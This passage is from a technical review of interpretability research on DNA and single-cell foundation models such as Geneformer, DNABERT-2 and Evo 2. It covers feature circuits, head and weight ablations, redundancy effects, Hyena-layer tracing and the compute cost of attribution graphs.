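Attention can change after an ablation, so these edges include effects that an attribution graph with frozen attention would miss. But they don't separate direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a DNA damage feature in Geneformer's first layer affects another damage feature at layer 5, which affects a cell-division feature at layer 17. Kendiukhov also finds an edge from the first feature to the last and describes it as a connection that bypasses layer 5, but the ablation doesn't rule out that the effect passes through the layer-5 feature.

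In each model, about 53% of the edges between annotated features joined features that shared at least one biological annotation. With Geneformer SAEs trained on several tissues, the share was about 69%, whichever cells the model was given. The biology that a circuit appears to show therefore depends on the SAE as well as the model. Pairs of biological processes linked in both models were 10.6 times as common as expected by chance, which is better evidence that the edges aren't artefacts of a single model.

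The edges were poor predictors of how genes control one another. Kendiukhov compared them with an experiment that suppressed genes one at a time in living cells. The direction of change matched in 56.4% of cases (guessing would give 50%), and the sizes of the changes were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.038). His earlier feature atlas, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), found specific responses to the right target genes for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. A circuit can describe a model accurately even if the model has learned which genes are active together but not how they control one another.

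### Tracing every feature in a layer

Choosing well-annotated features makes circuits easier to read but may miss important features. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov therefore ablated all 4,065 features at Geneformer's layer 5 that were active often enough to test, using 20 cells per feature, and measured the effects at three later layers. The analysis found 1,393,850 significant edges and took 17.7 hours on one laptop.

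This edge count is not comparable to the 52,116 edges that selective tracing had found, though the paper describes it as 27 times that total. The paper attributes the earlier total to 30 features, but that total came from 120 features at four layers. The earlier tracing also used ten times as many cells and more target layers. The 27-fold increase therefore does not measure what selective tracing missed.

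The average feature had 343 edges, but 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000 each. Eight of the 20 best-connected features (40%) had no biological annotation, compared with 46% of all features. Annotation is therefore a poor guide to how connected a feature is, and a search limited to annotated features would have missed those eight.

Kendiukhov also ablated features in groups of three to test for redundancy, using the ratio

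$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. The ratio averaged 0.59 for seven triplets from the same biological pathway and 0.74 for pairs. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. He concludes that the features are highly redundant and that the model has no combinations in which several features are needed together.

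The design allows other explanations, because each triplet contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11. If the first feature acts through the second and the second through the third, removing all three has little more effect than removing one, even though none is a backup for another.

The low ratios may also result from how the effect size is calculated. The procedure in the first study implies that $d$ divides the average change by the spread of the changes. If so, and if three equal effects vary independently between cells and add up, the average change triples but its spread grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, so the ratio is $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$. For pairs it is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. Both are close to the reported values, even though this calculation assumes no redundancy. Comparing the raw changes would avoid this problem.

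### What a graph of a DNA model would need

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of a DNA model. The protein and single-cell studies suggest that one is possible for a small model built on attention, but most of Evo 2's layers are Hyena layers. Researchers could freeze the gates in these layers, which are signals that scale other signals, at their observed values. This would leave a convolution, which is linear, so researchers could compute edges through it as they do through a frozen attention head, but the graph would not show how the model sets the gates.

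A graph for a variant must also trace the right output. Ameisen and colleagues trace the logit of one token, whereas a variant effect score adds up log-probabilities over many positions in two sequences. A single graph is enough for the changed base itself, because the difference between the logits for A and G accounts for the whole −3.11 in the earlier example. Patching between the reference and the variant cannot trace this part of the score.

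The other −2.54 comes from the bases after the change. Explaining it requires a graph for each sequence, with the log-probabilities of those bases combined into one output. The two graphs would have different frozen attention weights and gates. If a head stopped attending to the exon start because the GT was missing, the edge from the exon start would shrink in the variant's graph, but that graph would contain no path from the missing GT to the change in attention.

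## What have interventions on heads, layers and weights shown in DNA models?

Researchers have no attribution graph of a DNA model, so most causal evidence about the internal parts of these models comes from coarser experiments that remove or replace whole attention heads, layers or rows of weights. Many of these experiments start from attention because researchers can easily compare a head's attention weights with a map of genes and binding sites.

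### Attention maps and annotations

Researchers used such comparisons as explanations before testing them by intervention. *Explainability in transformer models for functional genomics* studied a model that finds the positions where cells start copying a gene into RNA, and described its heads as specialised in detecting transcription factor binding sites. The survey *Applications of transformer-based language models in bioinformatics* reports that researchers used attention maps from DNABERT, the predecessor of DNABERT-2, to rank input bases by importance and extract motifs. *The DNA dialect*, a guide to DNA language models, cites attention maps that link the two ends of an intron, and others from Nucleotide Transformer that link regulatory elements. It also warns that a single head gives an incomplete picture of a model with many.

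Extracting motifs from attention maps can fail to transfer even between closely related models. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* fine-tuned DNABERT and DNABERT-2 to recognise where yeast starts copying its DNA. DNABERT-2's attention maps had no distinct regions of high attention, so the researchers could not extract motifs from them.

A clear attention map would not settle the question either. A head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W x_j$ to the residual stream, and the map shows only the weights $a_{ij}$. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a splice site and 0.1 on another position. If $W x_j$ has length 0.1 at the splice site and 5 at the other position, the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with less attention contributes more. Later layers may also not use the head's output, or another head may supply the same information.

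*Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* correlated attention with biological annotations in DNABERT, Nucleotide Transformer and scGPT, and used GPT-4 to summarise what each head attends to. Ablating heads with strong biological associations reduced task performance more than ablating uninformative heads in the same layers. Matching heads to annotations can therefore help to find important heads, but ablation does not confirm that a head's label is correct, since a head that matches promoters may be important because of something else it carries.

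The open-source project *MINTS* set a stricter standard for calling a head a CTCF motif detector. The head's query–key scores had to correlate with motif strength at 0.5 or more, and it had to put at least twice as much attention on the motif as on matched background. None of DNABERT-2's 144 heads met either criterion across 51,249 sequences. The highest correlation was 0.30 and the highest attention ratio was 1.31.

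The same project patched individual heads in DNABERT-2 and measured the effect with classifiers trained on the model's layer-11 vectors. For promoters, the counterfactual replaced TATAAA, a motif found in some promoters, with GCGCGC. Restoring one head in layer 4 gave an average recovery of 1.40 over 327 pairs of sequences, which is more than full recovery. For splice sites at the start of an intron, the best head recovered 0.55 over 500 pairs.

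The promoter result is hard to interpret because the substitution changes GC content as well as the motif. GC content alone identified these promoters with an AUROC of 0.896, almost as high as the 0.914 from the model's vectors, so the head may carry information about composition. Rearranging the motif's letters, for example to ATAATA, would destroy the motif but keep the composition. GC content is a smaller problem for the splice sites, where its AUROC was only 0.656, compared with 0.895 for the model's vectors.

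### The stress test of scGPT and Geneformer

Annotated heads did much worse in a larger test on single-cell models. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether attention in scGPT and Geneformer, which read gene activity and not DNA, reflects how genes regulate one another. He compared it with experiments that suppress one gene in living cells and record which other genes change in activity. If attention between genes A and B reflects regulation, it should help predict whether B's activity changes when A is suppressed.

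In the 316-million-parameter version of Geneformer, attention at layer 13 predicted which genes changed when another gene was suppressed, with an AUROC of 0.704 averaged over 280 suppressed genes. The correlation between the two genes' activity did about as well, at 0.703. The variance of the potentially affected gene's activity reached 0.881, even though it contains no information about which gene was suppressed, because highly variable genes are more likely to register as changed after any intervention. Variance and two other simple properties of each gene together gave 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

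Attention still contained some information about regulation. Kendiukhov also scored all 324 heads against TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their target genes. The five best heads scored between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with an average of 0.58. He then removed heads and recomputed the prediction of affected genes. The preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), gives these results:

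| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| none | 0.704 |
| 5 best matches to TRRUST | 0.704 |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 |
| 50 best matches | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| 5 worst matches | 0.706 |

Removing the heads best aligned with known regulation had no significant effect, while removing 20 random heads caused a statistically significant drop in AUROC, though of only 0.007. The design of the test may explain this difference. The AUROC is computed from attention weights, not from Geneformer's own predictions, and the baseline of 0.704 equals the score of layer 13's attention. If the test uses that layer's attention, removing anything after it cannot change the result. This would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704, while removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Attention matched TRRUST best in late layers,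 so many of the top heads are probably too late to affect the score, whereas random heads come from all layers.

Kendiukhov also checked that the ablations changed the model's internal state. Removing heads that matched TRRUST changed Geneformer's logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. So these heads affect Geneformer's output, even though they aren't needed for the attention-based score. A more informative test would compare removing them with removing random heads from the same layers, and measure how well Geneformer predicts hidden genes.

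### Rows with unusually large outputs

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, made this kind of comparison for parts of MLPs, using controls from the same layer and each model's own training objective. Earlier work on text models had found single weights whose removal ruins the output. The team asked whether DNA models have similar weak points, and whether their importance can be seen in the weights.

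In the gated MLPs they studied, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, and each output number is a weighted sum of the products:

$$y_k = \sum_i d_{k,i}\,\phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights $d_{k,i}$ that produce $y_k$ form one row of a matrix. The model adds $y_k$ to number $k$ of the residual stream, so zeroing the row stops the MLP from changing that number at any position.

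For most models, the researchers ran one input and divided each row's largest output by the median for its layer. A row needed a ratio of at least 5 to become a candidate. For six models, they kept candidates from earlier work or an earlier selection rule. They settled on one candidate per model before measuring any damage, so they could not pick rows that happened to have large effects.

They tested 16 text models and six DNA models. In each, they zeroed the candidate row and, separately, five random rows from the same layer, and measured the relative change in loss. Zeroing the candidate raised the loss by more than the median for the random rows in 20 of the 22 models. In 19 models, the increase also exceeded the median for the layer's five largest other rows, so the size of the weights does not explain the candidate's importance.

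The effects on loss ranged from −0.79%, a slight improvement, to +698.87%, but the median difference from the random controls was only 0.88 percentage points. The true range may be wider, because the paper also reports that zeroing DNABERT-2's candidate lowered its loss by 13.2%.

To describe a row's structure, Tzanakakis and colleagues combined its weights into a matrix and computed the matrix's singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure its strength in different directions:

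$$U_k = \sum_i d_{k,i}\, g_i u_i^{\top}, \qquad q_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The spectral concentration $q_1$ is close to 1 when the row responds almost entirely to one pair of input directions. Across the 22 models, the rank correlation between $q_1$ and damage was only 0.07, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.51, although such a row might be expected to be a bottleneck. With so few models, a moderate link remains possible, but $q_1$ does not help predict which row will be critical. The overall size of the matrix correlated with damage at 0.44, but this correlation disappeared among the ten text models that predict the next token.

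The activation ratio was more informative within a layer. The team ablated 36 rows in one layer of a 3-billion-parameter GENERator and 36 in one layer of SmolLM2, a text model. Below 5, the ratio did not help predict the damage. Above 5, ablating rows with higher ratios generally did more damage, but there were large exceptions. In SmolLM2, ablating the row with the second-highest ratio raised the loss by 2.2%, while ablating the row with the fourth-highest raised it by 287%.

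### One row at the first position

In GENERator, the candidate is row 2371 in layer 4. Its output is largest at the first position, which holds an artificial start token and no DNA. Tzanakakis and colleagues removed or restored the row's output at selected positions:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 6.385 |
| row removed everywhere | 8.754 |
| removed only at the first position | 8.722 |
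| removed everywhere except the first position | 6.386 |
| removed everywhere, restored at the first position | 6.386 |
| removed everywhere, restored at another position | 8.754 |

Almost all of the damage comes from the first position. The experiment both removed and restored the effect and included another position as a control, so it provides much stronger evidence than a single ablation.

The damage is also very general. GENERator reads six bases at a time, so it has 4,096 possible tokens. The damaged model's loss is higher than the ln 4,096 = 8.32 that uniform guessing would give. The row therefore supports the model's predictions as a whole, and ablating it does not identify a mechanism for any particular biological signal.

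Removing the row lowered the average GC content of generated sequences from 42% to 31%. GC content also fell when the researchers replaced the row's weights with a random direction, scaled to cause about the same loss. The drop therefore doesn't depend on what the row had learned, and it isn't evidence that the row specifically controls GC content.

On average, the first position receives 38% of the attention in this model, 33 times what it would receive if attention were spread evenly. Many heads may attend to it by default when no other position is useful. The row could help to maintain this pattern, but the team did not intervene on attention, so the link may be coincidental.

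In Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version, the highest activation ratio was 2.22, below the threshold of 5, so the researchers ablated no rows. The model could still have a critical row, because the search used only one human sequence of 504 bases, and the evidence that ablating rows below the threshold does little damage comes from single layers of two other models. The search also covered only MLP rows, so it provides no information about the Hyena layers.

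### When two parts do the same job

Backup heads in text models showed that the effect of removing one part can depend on which others remain. For example, two hypothetical heads, A and B, might both carry the signal that an exon is open to the splice site, with either one enough for the later layers. As in the earlier splice example, the log-probability of the next 100 bases is −120 when the signal arrives and −123 when it does not.

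| Heads removed | Log-probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| none | −120 | 0 |
| A | −120 | 0 |
| B | −120 | 0 |
| A and B | −123 | 3 |

Ablating one head at a time would miss both. The size of the error is the interaction, defined as the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages:

$$E_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B = 3 - 0 - 0 = 3.$$

Removing two rows in layer 9 of DNABERT-2 together harms its predictions far more than the separate removals would suggest. Tzanakakis and colleagues measured the model's loss when filling in hidden tokens in 256 stretches of human DNA. Removing row 264 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing row 294 raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate effects (an interaction of 2.0118).

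One explanation is that each row can largely replace the other. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measures only the effect on the loss, not what information the rows carry.

The team also checked whether interactions matter beyond this pair. They removed ten rows in DNABERT-2 in various combinations and fitted two formulas to the results. One added up a separate effect for each row, and the other also included a term for each of the 45 pairs. On combinations left out of the fitting, the additive formula explained 58% of the variation in damage and the formula with pair terms explained 79%. The largest pair term was for rows 264 and 294.

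Removing two rows of weights can also do less damage than removing one of them. In SmolLM2, removing row 161 of layer 7 raised the loss by 287%, and removing row 749 raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. Row 161 is therefore essential only while row 749 is present. The researchers repeated the measurement with separate code and got the same values, but they do not propose a mechanism.

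The stress test of single-cell models includes a similar check on activation patching. Kendiukhov compared the total effect of an intervention with the sum of the effects of individual components,

$$R = \text{total effect} - \sum_i \text{effect of component } i.$$

If the components acted independently, $R$ would be zero apart from measurement error. After allowing for that error, $R$ differed from zero in 10 of 16 comparisons across three tissues. The median lower bound on its size was 72.5% of the total effect. Interactions this large make rankings of individual components unreliable, though 16 comparisons are too few to show how common the problem is.

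The sign of $R$ depends on whether heads are removed or restored. Removing either of the two invented heads alone has an effect of 0, so $R$ is 3. Restoring either one alone in a run where both are missing has an effect of 3, so $R$ is −3. The promoter experiment in *MINTS* resembles the second case. The average recovery per head was 0.16, so the recoveries of all 144 heads add up to about 23 times the full effect. Redundancy is one possible reason, but some of the excess may come from patches that overshoot.

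Shapley values divide credit more fairly by averaging a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. In the invented example, the first head added contributes 3 and the second contributes 0, so each gets 1.5. Exact values require testing every subset, or 1,024 combinations for ten components and $2^{144}$ for DNABERT-2's heads. Researchers must therefore sample the combinations or first narrow down the candidates. Testing only pairs of DNABERT-2's heads would take 10,296 joint ablations and would miss a behaviour that disappears only when three heads are removed.

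### The layer at which a prediction settles

Some studies measure the depth at which a model finishes processing a sequence. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) introduced one such measure for text models. It converts each layer's vector into a next-token prediction and records the layer at which that prediction becomes similar to the final one.

In *GDTR*, Cho, Kang and colleagues apply a related idea to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They define a base's settling depth as the first layer at which its vector stabilises relative to the model's final, normalised vector. Splice sites settled about two of the model's 32 layers earlier than other intron and coding positions. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the depths follow bell curves of equal width, a random splice site settles before a random comparison position about 62% of the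 time. Enhancer-like sequences showed a smaller shift of 0.19 standard deviations.

The researchers also edited the DNA. Changing the GT at the start of an intron made the position settle later, while shuffling the surrounding bases but not the GT made it settle 3.18 layers earlier. They think the model detects a motif separately from integrating it with its context, so an isolated GT needs little processing, while a GT in a realistic setting takes longer because the model combines it with other evidence. Evo 2 reads from left to right, so only the shuffled bases before the GT could have affected it.

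Settling depth describes the vectors but doesn't identify which parts of the network cause a prediction. Both edits changed the input and left the network intact. Early settling might also mean only that the next base is easy to predict, since the bases just after a splice site follow a common pattern. Comparing splice sites with other positions where the model is equally confident would test this. Researchers could test whether the early layers are sufficient by removing the later layers' contributions at splice sites and checking whether the predictions are preserved better than at matched positions.

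*Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, by an overlapping team (Cho, Kim and Kim), shows that the most informative layer need not be the one a classifier depends on most. The team measured how far each layer's vector moved at the variant for 8,008 single-base variants from ClinVar. In both Evo 2 and a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer, the layer that best separated harmful from harmless variants was near the middle of the network. A classifier given the measurements from all layers depended most on a different layer, which was fairly early in Nucleotide Transformer and late in Evo 2.

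The team found that layer by leaving one measurement at a time out of the classifier. They did not alter the DNA models, so the result shows which measurements the classifier depends on, but not which layers the models depend on. As with the two invented heads, neighbouring layers may also contain the same information. If they do, leaving out either one does little harm, and both look unimportant.

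### Learning a rule from the input

Evo 2's ability to learn from its context is a good target for intervention because the behaviour is clear but its mechanism is unknown. Breslow and colleagues tested this ability with artificial puzzles in which two randomly chosen bases stand for 0 and 1, and a third separates the examples. If A is 0, T is 1 and the rule is to flip every bit, AATTATAA is followed by TTAATATT. After several examples, the model is given a new string and has to write the output.

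The test used 100 rules on strings of eight bits. What each base stood for changed at random between trials, so the answers probably didn't come from memorised genomes. With one example, Evo 2 did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common output, and it became useful only with many examples. It did best on copying and local changes, while the comparison text models did better on rules that depend on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string.

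The strength at copying suggests induction heads or something similar. To flip a bit, such a head could find an earlier example with the same input bit and copy the corresponding output base. But simple copying doesn't require this search. Every string has eight bits, so the right base is always eight positions back, and a Hyena layer's convolution could retrieve it by distance alone.

Patching could help distinguish the two mechanisms. Two prompts would use the same input strings, but the outputs would follow the copying rule in one and the flipping rule in the other, so the correct answers to the final string would differ at every base. If patching the outputs of a few attention heads from one run into the other switched the answer, and those heads attended to the matching examples, this would support induction. If patching Hyena layers switched it instead, the model would be using another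 route. Varying the length of the strings within a prompt would show whether the mechanism finds the matching examples by their content or relies on a fixed distance.

The experiment should also disable the candidate heads and Hyena layers together, because if either group alone is enough to learn the rule, disabling only one would leave the model's answers unchanged.

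## Why are models with billions of parameters harder to trace?

A large DNA model is hard to trace because it has many components, reads long inputs, uses layers that most tracing tools don't handle, and needs very large transcoders. Only some of these problems grow with the parameter count. Evo 2 is a convenient example because Brixi and colleagues give the dimensions of three versions:

| | 1B base | 7B | 40B |
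|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.1 billion | 6.5 billion | 40.3 billion |
| Layers | 25 | 32 | 50 |
| Width of the residual stream | 1,920 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Hidden units per MLP | 5,120 | 11,264 | 22,528 |

Each layer combines an MLP with one operator that moves information between positions, either attention or a Hyena convolution.

### How many runs and how many nodes

For a single variant, patching every layer at every position of an 8,192-base window takes 262,144 runs on the 7B model and 50 × 8,192 = 409,600 on the 40B model. Each run needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter and base, which for the 7B model is 2 × 6.5 billion × 8,192 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁴. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at half its peak speed, so a run on the 7B model takes about 0.21 seconds. The full search would take about 15.5 hours on the 7B model and about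 150 hours on the 40B model.

Efficient code could reduce this considerably. If the variant is in the middle of the window, swaps in the first half have no effect, because a left-to-right model has the same activations before the variant in both runs. Each remaining swap affects only later layers and later positions, so it requires recomputing about an eighth of the network on average. The 7B search then takes as much computation as 131,072 / 8 = 16,384 full runs, or about an hour.

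This saving is not enough for smaller components. The 7B model has 11,264 × 32 × 8,192 ≈ 2.95 billion hidden-unit activations in the window, and patching them one by one with full runs would take about 20 years on one GPU. Attribution patching estimates all these effects in about a second, but with some approximation error. The number of components is therefore a serious obstacle only to exact patching.

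An attribution graph is more expensive because it also records connections. Suppose 64 features are active at each position in each layer, as in the published SAE. The graph then has

$$64 \times 32 \times 8{,}192 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

feature nodes before pruning, and 26.2 million for the 40B model. If every feature can affect any feature in a later layer at the same or a later position, the 7B graph has about 68 trillion possible edges. Storing them at two bytes each would take 136 terabytes.

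The full graph would take 41 days on one H100 if the backward pass for each node takes as long as a forward pass. This is a generous allowance because the gradients skip the MLPs. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of 64 features per layer. In the text models of Ameisen and colleagues, only about a hundred CLT features were active at each position. At that rate, the DNA graph would have about 819,000 nodes and take two days. Nobody has measured how many active features a CLT of Evo 2 would need.

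Most of the computation is due to the length of the input. With the same 64 features per layer, a 20-token prompt would give only 40,960 nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that building a graph for a 14-billion-parameter text model takes a minute or two when the graph is limited to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. The same limit on an 8,192-base window would reduce the computation to about half an hour but leave less than one node per base.

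### Single-base tokens and long contexts

In a text prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", a single word narrows down the subject, whereas Evo 2's input consists almost entirely of four letters that each occur everywhere. A motif has no single token, so the early layers have to assemble it from several positions. In a left-to-right model, the complete motif is available only from its last base onward, and its signal may end up further to the right. Patching one base at a time can easily miss this signal, so patching a short stretch at once is safer.

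Brixi and colleagues found a related effect when they trained their BRCA1 classifier. They averaged Evo 2's vectors over windows of 16 to 8,192 bases around the variant, and a 128-base window worked best. The useful information was apparently spread beyond the changed base, though the model's own score may depend on a different stretch of sequence.

Longer tokens shorten the input. GENERator's six-base tokens, for example, turn 8,192 bases into about 1,365 positions, which reduces the number of position pairs by a factor of 36. But a six-base motif such as TATAAA can start at any of six offsets relative to the token boundaries. It forms a single token at one offset and is split across two tokens at the other five. The model must learn to treat all six versions alike, and a circuit may contain separate paths for them.

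Long inputs also spread the evidence across more positions. Suppose 4,000 bases each contribute 0.001 to a feature for the ciliate genetic code, for a total of 4. Dropping contributions below 0.01 would remove all of them, while keeping 80% of the total influence would mean retaining 3,200 inputs. Adding up a feature's contributions across positions would give a shorter explanation, such as "the surrounding DNA has the composition of a ciliate genome", but would not show where the evidence is.

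At Evo 2's maximum length of 1,048,576 bases, the graph would have 2.1 billion nodes at 64 features per layer. Storing just the residual stream after each layer, at two bytes per number, takes 2.1 gigabytes for an 8,192-base window and 275 gigabytes for the full length.

Evo 2 can use distant sequence in its predictions. Brixi and colleagues hid a random 100-base sequence in up to a million bases of random DNA and placed a copy at the end. Mutating the first sequence changed the model's predictions for the copy, even at the longest distances. However, an exact repeat in random DNA is an unusually clear signal.

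### Inside StripedHyena 2

*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced StripedHyena 2, the architecture Evo 2 uses. It builds on a layer that *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) introduced for text. Models using that layer matched the quality of GPT-style models with 20% less computation and no attention.

A convolution computes a weighted sum of earlier positions, with weights that depend only on distance. By itself, it cannot treat a splice site differently from any other sequence at the same distance. A Hyena layer adds this ability by multiplying the signals before and after the convolution. It first computes three vectors at every position, $q$, $k$ and $v$, each by a linear map of the layer's input followed by a short convolution. The output at position $t$ is

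$$y_t = M\left(q_t \odot \sum_{s \le t} h_{t-s} \odot k_s \odot v_s\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors number by number, $h$ is the filter, which holds one weight per distance, and $M$ is a fixed matrix. The vector $k_s$ acts as a gate on what position $s$ sends, and $q_t$ as a gate on what position $t$ receives.

StripedHyena 2 has three kinds of Hyena layer, which differ in the length of this filter:

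- **Short (Hyena-SE):** the filter covers 7 bases.
- **Medium (Hyena-MR):** the filter covers 128 bases, and its weights tend to shrink with distance.
- **Long (Hyena-LI):** the filter covers the whole sequence. It is a sum of exponentials, $h_t = \sum_n R_n \lambda_n^{t-1}$. A term with $\lambda = 0.999$, for instance, loses half its strength every 693 bases.

The 32-layer model repeats these three kinds of Hyena layer in order, nine of each, and interleaves five attention layers. After training on 400 billion bases, this mixture reached a perplexity of 2.83, compared with 2.87 for long Hyena layers alone and 3.09 for attention alone. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next base, and guessing uniformly among the four letters gives 4. Ku and colleagues also report that at 40 billion parameters the design trains 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimised transformer, which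 uses attention throughout.

Filter lengths limit how far each convolutional layer can carry information. A short layer's main filter can bring information forward by at most 6 bases and a medium layer's by 127. Even a path through all 18 of these layers covers only about 1,200 bases, or roughly 1,300 with the small convolutions that produce $q$, $k$ and $v$. The model needs 4,000 to 8,000 bases of context to recognize the ciliate code, so some of the evidence must pass through the nine long Hyena layers or the five attention layers. A search for how the model carries that evidence can start with these 14 layers.

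### Tracing through frozen gates

The formula shows why freezing the gates makes a Hyena layer linear: with $q$ and $k$ fixed, only $v$ can vary. Each number in $v_s$ contributes

$$q_t \, h_{t-s} \, k_s \, v_s$$

to the corresponding number at position $t$, before the matrix $M$. In the invented splice site, the exon began 120 bases before the GT, within reach of a medium layer. If $q_t$ is 0.5, the filter weight at that distance is 0.4, $k_s$ is 3.0 and $v_s$ is 2.0, the contribution is 1.2.

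*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) rewrites several attention-free layers for text models as attention with implicit weights, so existing attribution methods work on them. In a Hyena layer, the implicit weight is $q_t h_{t-s} k_s$. However, a Hyena layer in Evo 2 7B has a separate map of these weights for each of its 4,096 channels, whereas an attention layer has 32 maps, one per head. Channels in the same group share the filter $h$, but their gates $q$ and $k$ differ.

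Freezing gates hides the cause of a change, just as freezing attention does. Suppose the variant without the GT lowers $q_t$ from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the other values unchanged. The contribution from the exon start falls from 1.2 to 0.24, but the graph has no path from the missing GT to the gate.

The gates can also be explained, because $q$ and $k$ are linear in the layer's input once the rescaling is frozen. Writing each input as a sum of features turns the product into a sum over triples, with one feature for each gate and one for the value. This expansion is exact apart from the features' reconstruction error. Attention is harder to expand this way, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at all positions. But with 64 active features at each position, the expansion has 64³ = 262,144 triples per channel for each pair of positions, even before counting the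 neighbours that the small convolutions mix in.

Attributing the output to each factor separately is simpler, but the attributions don't sum to the correct total. If any one of $q_t$, $k_s$ and $v_s$ were zero, the contribution of 1.2 would vanish. Each factor is therefore credited with the full 1.2, and the three attributions sum to 3.6.

### Circuits in text models without attention

No published study appears to have traced a circuit through Hyena layers, but researchers have adapted patching to Mamba, a text model with no attention. Each Mamba layer has a short convolution and a state, which it updates at every token:

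$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

Here $h$ is the state, not a filter. $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token, so what the model keeps, stores and reads out can vary from token to token.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied how a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching each layer at each position and removing whole layers both identified layers 0 and 39 as important. The researchers then blocked all layers from moving task-relevant information between tokens and restored them one at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layer 39 was in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18%. Layer 0 therefore mostly works within a single position. This experiment separates moving information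 from processing it, which would be just as useful in Evo 2.

The same study found that the convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one position to the right before the layer stores it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift in the induction circuit of a 130-million-parameter Mamba. That circuit otherwise resembles those in transformers. Every Hyena layer in Evo 2 also contains short convolutions, so information about a base may be stored a few positions after it. An experimenter who patches only the position of the GT could wrongly conclude that a layer doesn't use the splice site, when the layer has moved the signal to a later position.

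Wang and colleagues also compared SAE features in Mamba and Pythia, a transformer of similar size. The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match was 0.74 in Mamba and 0.76 in a second Pythia trained from a different random start. Changing the architecture therefore made little difference to the features, though the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Models with similar features can still differ in how those features connect.

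A circuit in such a model may also be hard to isolate. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a necessity score of 0.72 but a sufficiency score of only 0.58 for SAE-based circuits in Mamba, and concludes that several circuits cooperate. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) finds that the two steps of a retrieval mechanism can be in distant layers, which makes the mechanism harder to find by pruning.

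Hybrid text models, which combine attention with recurrent layers like Mamba's, are closer to Evo 2. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) removed components from three such models and concluded that only attention layers retrieve information from earlier in the prompt. If this held for Evo 2, researchers could look for retrieval in just the five attention layers among its 32 layers.

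Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a more complicated division of labour. Their models had to answer questions in two steps, such as identifying who owns an object and then where that person is. The researchers copied the model's state at the last token from one story into another that placed the same person elsewhere. If the model then gave the person's location in the second story, the copied state had carried the person's identity rather than the answer. In the hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the identity forward and the attention layers used it to look up the answer. In Nemotron-H, one of these hybrids, attention accounted for 95% of the conversion from identity to answer, although it made up only four of the 28 layers that move information.

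However, some recurrent layers could also retrieve information. Kale and colleagues took the recurrent layers that come after the final attention layer and replaced the fact stored in their memory with another one. In four of the seven hybrids tested, this raised the odds of the matching answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The other three showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. The two studies are compatible if recurrent memory can influence an answer but cannot supply it alone. The attention layers are a good place to start looking for induction in Evo 2, but researchers would have to test the long Hyena layers before ruling them out.

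### The size of a replacement model

Before building any graph, researchers must train transcoders to replace the MLPs. In a CLT, features in layer 1 of a 32-layer model write to 32 MLP outputs, features in layer 2 write to 31, and so on. This gives 32 × 33 / 2 = 528 decoder matrices. With 32,768 features per layer and a width of 4,096, the total is

$$528 \times 32{,}768 \times 4{,}096 \approx 70.9 \text{ billion}$$

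decoder weights, nearly 11 times as many as Evo 2 7B has parameters. The encoders add another 4.3 billion. The same calculation for the other versions, with eight features per number in the residual stream, gives:

| | Features per layer | Decoder matrices | Decoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 1B base | 15,360 | 325 | 9.6 billion |
| Evo 2 7B | 32,768 | 528 | 70.9 billion |
| Evo 2 40B | 65,536 | 1,275 | 684.5 billion |

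Keeping 32,768 features per layer for the 40B model would halve its total to 342 billion.

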